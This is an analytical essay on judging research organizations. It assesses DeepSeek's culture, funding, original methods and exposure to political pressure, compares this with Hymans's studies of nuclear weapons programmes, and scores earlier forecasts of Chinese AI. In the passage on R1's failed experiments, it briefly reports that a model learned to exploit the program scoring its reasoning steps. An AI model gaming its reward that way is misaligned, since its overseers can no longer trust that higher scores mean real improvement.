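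Liang said that experienced people may be the right choice for short-term goals, but that basic ability, creativity and passion matter more in the long run. In the 2024 interview, as Mok summarises it, he argued that Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people. Work at DeepSeek was divided "naturally", largely according to what employees wanted to do. Liang also said that anyone could use the training cluster's chips without approval, and that the new attention method in V2 started as one young researcher's own idea.

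This account comes from the founder, who had reasons to make it attractive. DeepSeek was competing for graduates with much larger companies, and a promise of freedom and unlimited chips helps with recruitment. Later reports add detail, but many of them also rely on Liang. Royle (2026), in *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*, quotes him as saying staff do no overtime and have no performance targets. 冯 says the research team has only two levels, Liang and everyone else. In 冯's account, Liang believes people can rarely do more than six to eight hours of good work a day, and that tired researchers make bad decisions that waste computing power.

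Testimony from staff would be better evidence, but little of it is public. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, report that one employee told a Chinese newspaper that the company's success proved the power of young people. An employee who speaks to the press just after a success is unlikely to criticise their boss. Former employees who now work for competitors would be more useful witnesses, especially on whether Liang accepted technical advice he disliked.

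Publications are a partial check on whether researchers can follow their own ideas. If they can, small groups should be publishing work outside the main product. The bibliography of *DeepSeek-V4* includes a 2025 paper by nine people on mathematical reasoning, and one by about 20 people on how information passes between a model's layers. The second paper's last author is a W. Liang, presumably the founder, which fits reports that he is closely involved in technical work. But small teams would also publish such papers if Liang had assigned the topics. A flat organization can also still have an inner circle, and the R1 paper labels 18 of its 194 contributors as "core".

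Young staff and an informal culture were also poor ways to tell DeepSeek apart from its competitors. Schneider and colleagues note that other Chinese AI laboratories preferred to hire people with little experience too. They translated notes from a closed discussion of DeepSeek among dozens of Chinese AI researchers and investors on 26 January 2025. The participants called culture DeepSeek's main advantage, but they thought its research culture resembled ByteDance's. An analyst looking for that culture in 2024 would therefore also have found it at ByteDance, which did not produce R1.

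The participants also credited DeepSeek with a narrow focus. It had given up work on *multimodal* models, which handle images or sound as well as text, to concentrate on language. Another translation, Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, includes a rumour that Liang labelled training data himself. The rumour would fit the company's habit of listing data labellers as authors. Data quality is a large part of algorithmic efficiency, but many laboratories treat labelling as routine work for contractors, so labellers' status is worth checking.

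These descriptions may soon be out of date. In June 2026 DeepSeek said it wanted to "at least double the size of every department" (Hale, *Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI*, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) describes rapid expansion by October. Hundreds of additional employees will find it hard to report to one man, and because DeepSeek depends so heavily on Liang's judgement, it would suffer if he made a serious mistake or left.

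### Patient funding

A laboratory that has to earn money quickly will tend to work on products it can sell within months. Analysts should find out who pays for the research, what they expect in return and how soon. Company registers show who the shareholders are, though the terms of an investment are usually private. A laboratory is strong in this respect if it can spend a year on an idea that fails without losing its budget.

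DeepSeek was in that position until 2026, because High-Flyer paid for everything and Liang controlled both companies. He may not have planned it that way. labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4*, which summarises a Chinese press article, says that Liang met investors briefly in 2023 and proposed a cap on their returns. None of them invested. DeepSeek therefore stayed independent partly because investors would not accept Liang's terms, although the terms also showed how much he valued his independence.

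Patient funding had a drawback. A company with no outside investors has no market value, so its employees cannot tell what their shares or options are worth. labindex reports that DeepSeek's staff began to question their agreements as competing companies went public and their share prices rose. Liang then began working to establish a valuation. An analyst who treated the lack of outside investors purely as a strength would have missed this pressure on the core team.

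The new investors have not obviously changed DeepSeek's priorities. In *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth*, Li (2026) describes the company in July 2026 as still putting research first. But DeepSeek has since presented growth plans to investors, and it is hiring for products as well as research. Whether it keeps funding long projects after a commercial disappointment will show its priorities better than what it tells the press in a good year.

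Money and patience are also not enough, as Iraq's enrichment programme showed. A laboratory funded for years without visible results may be attempting something difficult, or nobody may be checking its work.

### Engineering skill from trading

High-Flyer gave DeepSeek people as well as money. Liang said in the 2023 interview that many of the fund's original staff had worked on AI. An analyst can check staff biographies and job advertisements for experience with fast trading systems. DeepSeek still recruits from trading firms. Chow (2026), in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team amid agentic AI*, reports that the company hired an engineer from the trading firm Jane Street in May 2026 to work on the software that turns a model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own.

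A background in trading gives reason to expect engineering skill, but what the engineers have built is better evidence. DeepSeek has released DeepGEMM, code for fast 8-bit multiplication on Nvidia chips, and anyone with the right hardware can measure its speed. Its lead author, Zhao Chenggang, belongs to the Key Team. Utilisation figures are also useful if they agree with a model's published size and training time, as V3's do.

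Prices are another clue. DeepSeek priced V2 so low that it started a price war among Chinese AI companies in 2024. Liang told Waves that DeepSeek had set the price at its costs plus a modest profit. A low price can also come from a subsidy, and outsiders cannot see the company's accounts. But V2's published design explained much of its low cost, which made Liang's statement more credible than the low price alone would have.

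Participants in the January 2025 discussion warned that methods for improving efficiency on 2,000 chips may work badly on 10,000, where keeping the system stable becomes more important. DeepSeek had demonstrated its skill on a cluster of 2,048, which did not guarantee the same skill on a larger one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports training a newer model on 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as V3, without instability. That is good evidence that the engineers can manage longer runs, though managing more chips is a different problem.

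### Original methods

A laboratory that only copies others will fall behind when those others stop publishing. An analyst can judge whether a team is able to invent by reading its technical papers and checking whether other groups reproduce or adopt its methods. Two of DeepSeek's methods from 2024 are good examples, because both appeared well before R1 and later contributed to it.

The V2 paper of May 2024 introduced *multi-head latent attention*. When a language model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. This store, the *KV cache*, takes up more of a chip's memory as the text gets longer. DeepSeek's method compresses each token's keys and values into one short list and stores only that. V2's cache was 93.3 per cent smaller than that of the company's previous large model, so the same memory could hold about 15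 times as much text. V2's maximum writing speed was 5.76 times the earlier model's, although other design changes contributed.

DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics described in February 2024, introduced a cheaper form of reinforcement learning called *group relative policy optimization*. The usual method trains a second model to predict how good each answer will be, which takes up memory and computing power. DeepSeek removed the second model. Its system writes several answers to the same question and compares each one with the rest of the group:

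advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem, and the four correct ones each earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. For R1, that model was V3.

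Outsiders can check such methods more easily than a company's culture. The V2 weights are public, and other researchers can run the training algorithm themselves. A method can still look more impressive than it is if a paper gives an old idea a new name or compares the method with a weak alternative. Publishing first also does not prove that a laboratory discovered a technique first, because American companies had kept some of the same techniques secret.

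A laboratory can also be good at catching up without being original. Participants in the January 2025 discussion thought R1 had caught up quickly partly because its task was not especially difficult, and that followers need about a tenth of the compute pioneers do. DeepSeek's later paper, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, calls the optimisation procedure in post-training "unremarkable". It attributes essentially all the gains at that stage to better data and practice tasks, so an analyst who counted new algorithms would have missed that improvement.

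### Frankness about failure

Research papers usually describe what worked. Reports of failed experiments show which alternatives a team has tested and suggest that its staff can admit mistakes. An analyst can search papers for abandoned methods and unfavourable results, then compare the text with the data.

The R1 paper has a section on unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek's researchers tried rewarding the model for each correct step of its reasoning as well as for the final answer. They found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the program that scored its steps. They also tried *tree search*, in which a program explores many possible continuations, as game-playing programs do with moves. Language offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and they struggled to train a model to identify the promising ones. Many researchers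 had suspected that OpenAI's o1 used methods like these, so the failures were of interest to other laboratories. The paper also discloses that an early version of R1 mixed languages and was hard to read.

DeepSeek had shown similar care before. In *Revisit DeepSeek Key Papers*, binghe2727 notes that the company said in an early paper that it would avoid "benchmark decoration", meaning tricks that raise test scores without making a model better. The company showed that fine-tuning alone could raise scores on some code and mathematics tests by more than 20 points, which gives outsiders a reason to distrust high scores, including DeepSeek's own.

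But a laboratory risks little by admitting failures once it has found something that works, and it can choose which failures to reveal. It may also describe honestly reported figures too favourably. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the performance of its pre-trained model as "fully on par" with its predecessors. Yet the model scores 42.3 on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 55.2 for the larger V4-Pro, and is more than six points behind it on a test with long documents. Readers can see these gaps because DeepSeek published the scores, but the description alone would give them a different impression.

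The failures a laboratory publishes are failed experiments. They don't show whether its management culture has other problems, such as employees being unable to tell Liang that the whole strategy is wrong. Well-documented cases of a laboratory changing course after criticism from its own staff would be much stronger evidence.

### Political interference

DeepSeek's success in 2025 made it more important to the Chinese government and therefore more vulnerable to official interference. An analyst should look for signs that officials influence technical choices, restrict staff travel or decide what the company can publish. The most useful sign of strength is a technical decision that the company makes against official preferences and does not have to reverse.

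Most of the evidence comes from press reports with anonymous sources. *The Information* reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. Such limits may protect secrets and keep people from leaving, but they also cut researchers off from foreign colleagues and could deter recruits. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei chips. Technical problems delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

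If that account is right, officials influenced a technical choice, but the engineers were able to reverse it when it failed. This interference is milder than what Hymans described in Iraq, where scientists worked under threat. Political pressure is also hard to separate from commercial motives. A company that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips has good reasons of its own to make its models work on Huawei's, as DeepSeek did with V4.

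Checking for state investors does not settle whether a company is under pressure either, since the reported pressure over chips came a year before they bought shares. Quiet pressure leaves few traces, so an absence of reports is only weak evidence that a company is free of it. Unexplained delays, a sudden change of chip supplier or the end of technical publications would each justify a closer look.

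### A checklist

The table puts the indicators that are hardest to stage first.

| Indicator | Where to look | Sign of strength | How it can mislead | DeepSeek's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original methods | Papers, released weights, work by other groups | Others reproduce and adopt the methods | New names for old ideas; rivals' secret work | Strong: two important methods in 2024 |
| Engineering skill | Released code, utilisation, prices | Outsiders can confirm the speed | Subsidised prices; skill may not carry over to larger clusters | Strong on about 2,000 chips; less certain on far larger clusters |
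| Core team | Author lists, career moves | The same people work on successive models | Name mix-ups; departed staff still credited | Strong until late 2025, then at least four core departures |
| Patient funding | Company registers, investment terms | Long projects survive setbacks | Money without results; staff unsure what their options are worth | Strong until 2026; new investors not yet tested |
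| Frankness about failure | Failed experiments, unfavourable scores | Costly admissions, with data | Harmless failures; flattering summaries | Good, with some generous wording |
| Freedom from political interference | Travel rules, chip choices, delays | Engineers can reverse officials' choices | Pressure is often invisible | Mixed: reported pressure over chips and travel |
| Management | Staff testimony, small-team papers | Researchers choose projects and can disagree | Founders advertise; rivals may have the same culture | Promising, but mostly Liang's own account |

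## How far organizational indicators can be trusted

DeepSeek does well on most of the seven indicators, but it had already succeeded when most people examined it. A harder test is a prediction made from organizational evidence before the outcome was known. Hymans made one about North Korea in 2008, two years after its first nuclear test.

### Hymans's forecast for North Korea

Most analysts judged North Korea's capacity by its plutonium. They thought the country might have had enough for one or two bombs by the early 1990s and for at least five by 2008, and many assumed it could build an arsenal whenever it liked. Hymans (2008) objected in *Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions and Capacities* that a usable weapon also needs many other technologies to work together, which takes good management. He applied the lesson of Libya, quoting the WMD Commission's warning against equating procurement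 with capability.

Outsiders knew very little about how the North Korean programme worked, so Hymans reasoned from the type of government. He classed North Korea as an extreme case of neopatrimonial rule, in which the leader runs the state as a family business and nobody else has a secure position. Such a leader lacks legitimacy, so he motivates people with bribes and threats, sets departments against one another and interferes in details he should delegate. Hymans therefore expected North Korea's programme to suffer the same loss of staff, erratic technical choices and crash efforts that he later described in other countries.

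His closest comparison was Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu, another heavily industrialised communist dictatorship that had secretly extracted plutonium. Ceaușescu's wife Elena controlled science policy and favoured institutes whose staff would promote her for a Nobel Prize. Forced labourers built the nuclear power stations. After more than a decade of effort, the weapons project had barely started when Ceaușescu died in 1989.

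The direct evidence from North Korea was thin but seemed to fit. Most estimates put the October 2006 test at between 0.2 and 1 kiloton (a kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). North Korea had reportedly told China that it was aiming for 4 kilotons, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15. Every other country's first test had yielded at least several kilotons. About 250 North Korean specialists had trained at the Soviet nuclear institute in Dubna during the Cold War, but only about 25 defended a thesis and only two earned a doctorate. The main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, stood on a flood plain, and river water seeped into its basements. Floods in 1995 and 1996 cut off its main power source for months, the emergency generators failed, and equipment froze in winter.

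Hymans concluded that North Korea would not have a working arsenal soon and that one "might never happen at all". His stated aim was to stop others from settling on the worst case too early, and he didn't insist that he was right. He accepted that the programme might recover if its managers learned from their mistakes, but he thought governments of this kind were bad at learning. He argued that China had succeeded under Mao because powerful officials had protected the scientists, and he could not imagine the Kim family leaving its scientists alone.

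### Five more tests

North Korea has tested six nuclear devices, the last in September 2017. The estimated yields increased (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and Pollack, in *North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Programs*, cites an estimate of up to 150 kilotons for the last test. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in the SIPRI yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, estimate that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads and had enough fissile material for at least 90.

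Hymans was probably right that North Korea could not have fielded an arsenal at will in 2008. His remark that it might never do so is hard to judge, because no outcome could have proved it wrong. Miller's study of American assessments excluded about a fifth of them for similar vagueness. Hymans was clearly wrong that a government like North Korea's would be bad at learning from its mistakes.

### Theory, evidence or persistence

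One possible source of error is the theory. North Korea remained a family dictatorship after Kim Jong Un succeeded his father in late 2011, but its management of scientists seems to have changed. In *Why North Korea succeeded at getting nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2018), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, writes that Kim purged other institutions but spared the scientists, gave them better food rations and new apartments, and reportedly tolerated failure as part of research. In Libya, nuclear scientists earned low salaries, had to serve in the army and sometimes stayed away from work for long periods, apparently without the government noticing.

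Libya and North Korea both bought centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network, but only North Korea built a bomb. This is good evidence that something besides purchases matters, but it gives little support for judging management by the type of government, since Qaddafi and Kim were both personal dictators. Braut-Hegghammer had already observed in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that some such rulers are more incompetent than others and that outsiders can misjudge which ones.

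Researchers disagree about how well Iraq's nuclear programme was managed, even though they could question its scientists after the country's defeat. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, Saddam Hussein made the programme more meritocratic and gave it almost unlimited resources. She thinks it was close to a breakthrough in 1990 and would probably have produced weapons by the mid- to late 1990s if he had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans thought its leaders had demoralised the scientists, and wrote in 2008 that later interviews with Iraqi officials had undermined the belief that it was on the verge of success. An analyst with much less evidence should not expect to judge a secret programme accurately from abroad.

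Hymans's evidence about North Korea was also weaker than it looked. The count of doctorates measured the training of an earlier generation and left out whatever the staff had since learned by running a reactor and extracting plutonium. A single weak test in 2006 showed how good the design was then, but not how quickly the designers would improve it.

Building on a flood plain was a blunder, but competent programmes make blunders too. Kristensen and Korda report that the Sentinel, a new American intercontinental missile, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and far more of its test launches have failed than succeeded. Yet both countries can build missiles. To know whether mistakes like those at Yongbyon predict failure, Hymans would have needed to know how often successful programmes make them.

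Hymans also gave too little weight to persistence. In the record of 17 weapons projects that Hymans (2012) later compiled, North Korea took 29 years from start to success. But an agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for about eight of those years, from 1994 to 2002, so part of the delay was due to diplomacy rather than mismanagement.

A government also needs uninterrupted time. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) attributes North Korea's success mainly to South Korea's refusal to risk war. In June 1994 President Kim Young-sam pleaded with the United States not to bomb Yongbyon, and years later he privately regretted doing so. Israel, by contrast, attacked nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 and 2026. The article concedes that geography made the choice harder for South Korea, since nearly all of the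 country lies within range of the North's artillery and short-range missiles.

Military attack explains the failure of some nuclear programmes better than others. The 1981 attack did not stop Iraq, since Saddam ordered his scientists to start a weapons programme afterwards. Hymans counts Syria's project as a failure, but bombing is a serious alternative to mismanagement as the explanation. Including bombed programmes in a list of failures exaggerates how many failed because of mismanagement.

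Foreign technology may account for part of North Korea's progress with missiles. Pollack describes two explanations for the sharp fall in failed launches in 2017. Engineers may have learned from earlier failures, especially those of the Musudan missile, which succeeded only once in 2016, or they may have finally been using Russian designs and expertise acquired after the Soviet collapse. Pollack finds some truth in both. The second explanation still requires engineers who can use the designs, but it makes the improvement weaker evidence of good management.

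The theory, the evidence and the neglect of persistence all contributed to the error, but treating early incompetence as permanent was decisive. A badly run programme can still succeed if its government keeps funding it, nobody destroys it, and the staff get to try again.

### A model tested on the past

Five governments or programmes make a small sample. Coles, Dalton and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tried a more systematic approach in *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity for Nuclear* (2011), but they measured how inclined a state was to seek nuclear weapons, not how competent it would be at building them.

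They built a *Bayesian network*, a model in which the state of each factor changes the probabilities of the factors connected to it. Its technical factors were nuclear technology, fissile material and economic capacity, and its social factors included regional stability, diplomatic isolation and membership of non-proliferation treaties. For each country and year, the model gave probabilities for five levels of propensity, from very low to very high.

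Coles and colleagues then *back-cast*, which means they ran the model for past years and compared its results with the historical record. For the record they used a list by the political scientists Singh and Way, who had classified countries as not interested in nuclear weapons, exploring them, pursuing them or acquiring them. They translated each class into probabilities for the same five levels and calculated how far the model was from it:

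distance = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*₅ − *b*₅)²]

Here the *a*s are the model's probabilities and the *b*s are those from the record. A perfect match scores 0 and the worst possible match about 1.41. For a country with no interest in weapons, the probability of "very low" in the record is 99 per cent. A model that split its probability evenly between "very low" and "low" would score 0.69.

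| Factors in the model | Average distance from the record |
|---|---|
| Technical only | 0.83 |
| Social only | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.73 |

The combined model was closer to the historical record than the technical one 59 per cent of the time. That improvement is real but modest, and several features of the test make it look larger than it is. A strict back-cast would use only what people knew at the time. Coles and colleagues used data from each past year, but the experts who set the model's probabilities in the 2000s already knew which countries had sought the bomb. Coles and colleagues also report that the results changed when they translated Singh and Way's classes differently.

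The reported statistical significance is very high, but the calculation counts each year of a country's history as separate evidence. Canada's lack of interest in 1975 adds little to the evidence from 1974. Few countries ever sought weapons, so a model could also improve its average score mainly by being more confident about those that did not. Among the 16 countries that Coles and colleagues discuss in detail, the model missed Libya, where it rated both the technical and the social factors low.

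The study therefore supports combining different kinds of evidence, but it offers little support for the checklist used on DeepSeek. The study's social factors describe a country's politics and foreign relations, and none measures how well a manager treats scientists or whether a team stays together.

### Llama 4 and China's empty data centres

Meta released its first Llama 4 models in April 2025. It had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips and had made Llama 3.1, but many developers found the new models disappointing. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a public ranking of chatbots, where it did much better than the version people could download. It also postponed its largest model, Behemoth. Meta's leaders evidently believed that more chips would not be enough. In June 2025 the company bought a large stake in Scale AI and hired Alexandr Wang, who had given the estimate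 of 50,000 H100s for DeepSeek, to lead a reorganised AI division.

Poor organization may explain less of this case than Meta's plentiful hardware suggests. Maverick, the more capable of the two models that Meta released, has 17 billion active parameters, compared with 37 billion for V3, so each token of its training text took less than half as much arithmetic. Meta's huge stock of chips is a poor guide to the computing power behind Maverick, which used only a small part of it. Meta had also switched the Llama series from dense models to a mixture of experts, and a change of that size can go wrong even in a well-managed laboratory.

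The checklist also probably would not have given a clear warning. Meta could fund research for years without earning money from it, published its weights and had strong engineers. It had lost important staff, including two researchers who co-wrote the first Llama paper and left in 2023 to help found the French company Mistral. But Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so an analyst who took those departures as a sign of decline would have been wrong at first, though apparently right later.

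In 2025 journalists reported that many new AI data centres in China were partly or wholly unused. Local governments and investors, some with little experience of AI, had rushed to build them, often where electricity was cheap. A count of installed chips would have overstated how much useful work China was doing with them.

Poor planning is one explanation, but demand was also changing. Models can be trained far from any customer, but a service that answers users' questions works better close to them, and the spread of reasoning models increased the need for computing to run such services. By 2026 the leading companies were more concerned about scarcity than empty buildings. They relied heavily on chips abroad, and the price of high-end Nvidia chips was rising. A country can have both idle chips and a shortage if the idle ones are too slow, too scattered or in the wrong place.

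The idle centres are also weak evidence about Chinese laboratories. The local officials who built them did not manage DeepSeek, and their mistakes did not stop it from training V3 on its own cluster. An analyst who wants to predict an organization's results has to judge that organization.

### Why success makes a culture look good

Most descriptions of good management appear after the success they are meant to explain. Braut-Hegghammer and Pollack both wrote about Kim Jong Un's treatment of scientists within weeks of the 2017 tests, and both drew on reporting by the *New York Times*. Kim's tolerance of failure would have looked like incompetence if the missiles had kept exploding. DeepSeek is a partial exception, because Liang gave his two main interviews before R1, but few foreign analysts paid attention to them until R1 made the company famous.

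Theories can also be shaped by hindsight. The Belfer Center's *Explaining North Korea's Unlikely Success* summarizes a Harvard seminar in which a researcher proposed that personal dictators manage weapons programmes better when they are safe from coups and ethnic conflict, because they can pay more attention to the work. The theory fits both North Korea and Iraq, but the researcher knew both outcomes before proposing it, and concedes that evidence from inside the North Korean programme is too scarce to test it satisfactorily.

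A second difficulty is that nobody has collected the failures. Suppose that 10 of 100 laboratories succeed, and that nine of those 10 have young staff and few managers. That sounds impressive until someone checks the other 90 and finds that 60 of them have the same traits. Of the 69 laboratories with those traits, nine succeeded, or 13 per cent, which is barely better than the 10 per cent for all laboratories. These numbers are invented, but they show what is missing. The value of an indicator depends on this ratio:

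share of successful laboratories with the trait / share of unsuccessful laboratories with the trait

In the example, the ratio is 90 per cent divided by 67 per cent, or about 1.35. A ratio of 1 would make the trait useless as an indicator. For DeepSeek's traits, writers have described part of the numerator and almost none of the denominator. Chinese researchers saw a similar culture at ByteDance, which suggests that the ratio may be low.

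People also stage the signs of progress they expect others to look for. In the late 1980s Romanian managers invited Donald Anderson, an engineer from the Canadian power company Ontario Hydro, supposedly to start up their first reactor. He toured the plant and told them it would not run for many years. The managers glanced nervously at what he took to be hidden television monitors. Hymans thinks they wanted his visit to convince their own leaders that the project was advancing. Anderson could tell how far behind it was because he knew reactors and could inspect this one. Someone who knew only that a respected Canadian engineer had arrived to start it up would have thought the project was nearly finished.

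North Korea also makes a show of its successes. Pollack notes that it has published many photographs of Kim watching missile tests, but none of him at a failed test. An analyst who used official photographs to estimate the failure rate would therefore get zero.

Judgements of culture can also be stereotypes. G. W. Read of DuPont judged Soviet industry by the mechanics at one ammonia plant, and many American scientists thought an ideological dictatorship could not do advanced physics. Hymans was much more careful and named specific symptoms that an observer could look for, such as constant changes of staff. But outsiders could see few of these symptoms in North Korea, so his conclusion rested mostly on classifying the state as "neopatrimonial". He called China, which did not fit, "the exception that proves the rule".

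Flattering stereotypes carry the same risk. Someone who has not examined a particular team has no more evidence for "Young Chinese researchers without foreign training are bold" than for "Chinese researchers can only copy." A useful check is to ask what evidence about the team would change that person's mind.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would use laboratories chosen before anyone knew how they would do. A researcher might take every company that had released a language model of a certain size by a fixed date, including those that later closed. Raters would score each one on the seven indicators using only documents from before that date, with the laboratories' names removed where possible. They would work separately so that the researcher could check whether they agreed. Names would be hard to hide from specialists, so it would be safer to have them rate laboratories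 now and wait for the results.

The researcher would also have to choose the right outcome to measure. Laboratories with more chips tend to make better models, so ranking laboratories by raw capability would favour wealthy ones. Good management should appear mainly in *b*, the part of capability that Ho and colleagues attribute to methods rather than compute. Calculating *b* requires a reliable figure for training compute, which many companies keep secret, so the sample would probably favour the more open ones.

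Forecasters would then predict each laboratory's result from hardware alone, from the indicators alone and from both, the comparison that Coles and colleagues made for states. They should give probabilities and accept a score for every forecast. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives a laboratory a 70 per cent chance of success scores 0.09 if it succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, and lower scores are better. "Might never happen" could not take part until its author turned it into a number and a date.

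The largest obstacle is that there are too few laboratories. Suppose a trait raises a laboratory's chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent, which would make it a very useful indicator. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 60 laboratories with the trait and 60 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. There are probably not that many laboratories training competitive models. Following several models from each laboratory would provide more results, but successive models from one team are no more independent than successive years in one country's history.

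## Forecasts of Chinese AI before January 2025, and what the evidence then supported

Nobody has run that test on AI laboratories, but analysts published many forecasts about Chinese AI before January 2025, and enough time has passed to score them. Most of the sceptics had reasons other than chip counts for doubting that China could compete, so DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against counting chips than it would be if they had relied on that method.

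### How far behind China was

Epoch AI rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every leading model on this index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report from the security company Recorded Future, put the gap at three to six months in May 2025.

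Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a fair guide to how far China trails. Any forecast that China would by now be ahead, or still be several years behind, was wrong.

### Forecasts that China would catch up

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted that the United States would lead for another five years and China would then catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). This was a good forecast. OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later, and China has never been much more than a year behind since. But Schmidt gave little evidence for his prediction beyond his high opinion of Chinese engineers.

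Schmidt made a more detailed case with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison in *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (Allison and Schmidt, 2020). They warned that China was on course to overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. Their essay, on the Belfer Center's website, compares the countries on products, financial markets, research papers and patents, international contests, talent, and national conditions such as regulation and attitudes to privacy. It cites a Chinese payment app with 900 million users, compared with 22 million for Apple's in the United States. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a facial recognition contest, and China produced almost three times as many computer science graduates as the United States.

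They also noted that China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. But they wrote that "brain power matters more than computing power", and they expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced chips throughout the decade, so such a lead was consistent with their forecast.

Their decade runs until 2030, so the forecast has not yet failed. But few of their indicators were relevant to language models. Purchase records from payment apps, for example, are little help in teaching a model to write code. Allison and Schmidt did better with a conditional forecast that has received less attention. They thought China would have the advantage if progress came from applying known methods to large amounts of data, and the United States would have it if progress came from breakthroughs. Large language models were a breakthrough, and American companies led their development.

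The optimists had better evidence by August 2024, when ITIF, a Washington think tank, published *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024). The report drew on papers, patents, talent, investment and expert interviews, and concluded that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up. It gave no date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong. But the report also used scores from SuperCLUE, a test of models in Chinese. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 79 to 73 in April 2024 and by 81 to 77 in June, when DeepSeek-V2 was one of three Chinese models tied on 76, just behind Alibaba's Qwen2.

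The narrowing of the gap from six points to four is weak evidence of a trend, because the test seems to have changed. The original GPT-4's score fell from 75 in April to 73 in June. It is safer to compare scores within the June list, where V2 was five points behind the best model in the world, at least in Chinese.

### Forecasts that China would stay behind

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, had long argued that outsiders overrated China. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), he estimated each country's share of the world's AI capability by averaging four equally weighted "drivers".

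| Driver | China | United States | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 | 20.5 |
| Companies and investment | 25.9 | 41.1 | 15.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 | −14.5 |
| Average | 17 | 33 | 15 |

Hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the net American lead. Without it, China would have scored 21 and the United States 28, giving China three-quarters of the American score instead of half. This index comes closer to a hardware count than the other assessments discussed here, but it measured the wrong hardware. Ding used each country's share of world semiconductor production and the funding of companies that make FPGAs, a type of reconfigurable chip. Neither measure includes chips bought from abroad, such as High-Flyer's A100s.

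The data score had a similar problem. Ding had no comparable figures for data, so he used the number of mobile phone users, which put China far ahead. Five years later he listed a shortage of good Chinese-language training text as one reason Chinese language models lagged.

Ding presented the index as a rough first attempt, and its main message, that China was not winning, has held up. It contradicted the conventional wisdom at the time, which Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, described as the belief that China was close to leading the world. The Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne were also sceptical, arguing in 2020 that China was less likely to overtake the United States in AI than Japan had been in computers in the 1980s, because China could not produce fundamental innovations. China has not taken the lead so far, but DeepSeek's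 new methods are evidence against their claim about innovation.

ChatGPT made the sceptical view much more common. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China’s AI Prowess*, wrote that in language models China trailed its rivals by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years. They wanted to persuade Americans that regulating AI would not hand the lead to China, and they gave several reasons for the lag:

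- Chinese laboratories mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research. Researchers at one Beijing institute had even plagiarised large parts of a literature review.
- China could not make leading chips. Of the Chinese language models whose chips Ding and Xiao could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and only three used Chinese ones.
- A slowing economy and strict regulation were driving start-ups to move abroad.
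- Censorship made chatbots risky to release, and methods for keeping them off forbidden subjects also made them less useful.

They also warned that the parameter count of the Chinese model WuDao 2.0 was misleading. Journalists had been impressed that it was ten times that of OpenAI's GPT-3, but WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the total. Adding parameters also does not necessarily make a model better, especially without more data and computing power to match.

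Toner and colleagues were right that China was not about to surge ahead, but the longest lag Epoch has found since 2023 is 14 months, about half what the Chinese researchers had told them. Their point about chips has held up better than some of their others, because DeepSeek did depend on Nvidia. The expectation that Chinese labs would imitate was a poor guide to DeepSeek, which published a new attention method within a year. Censorship did not prevent good work either, since DeepSeek's V2 avoided subjects the government forbids and still did very well at mathematics and code.

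In an interview the same month, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding gave a shorter estimate, saying that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. That figure came from comparing release dates and test results, and it was closer to the later gaps than the researchers' opinions were.

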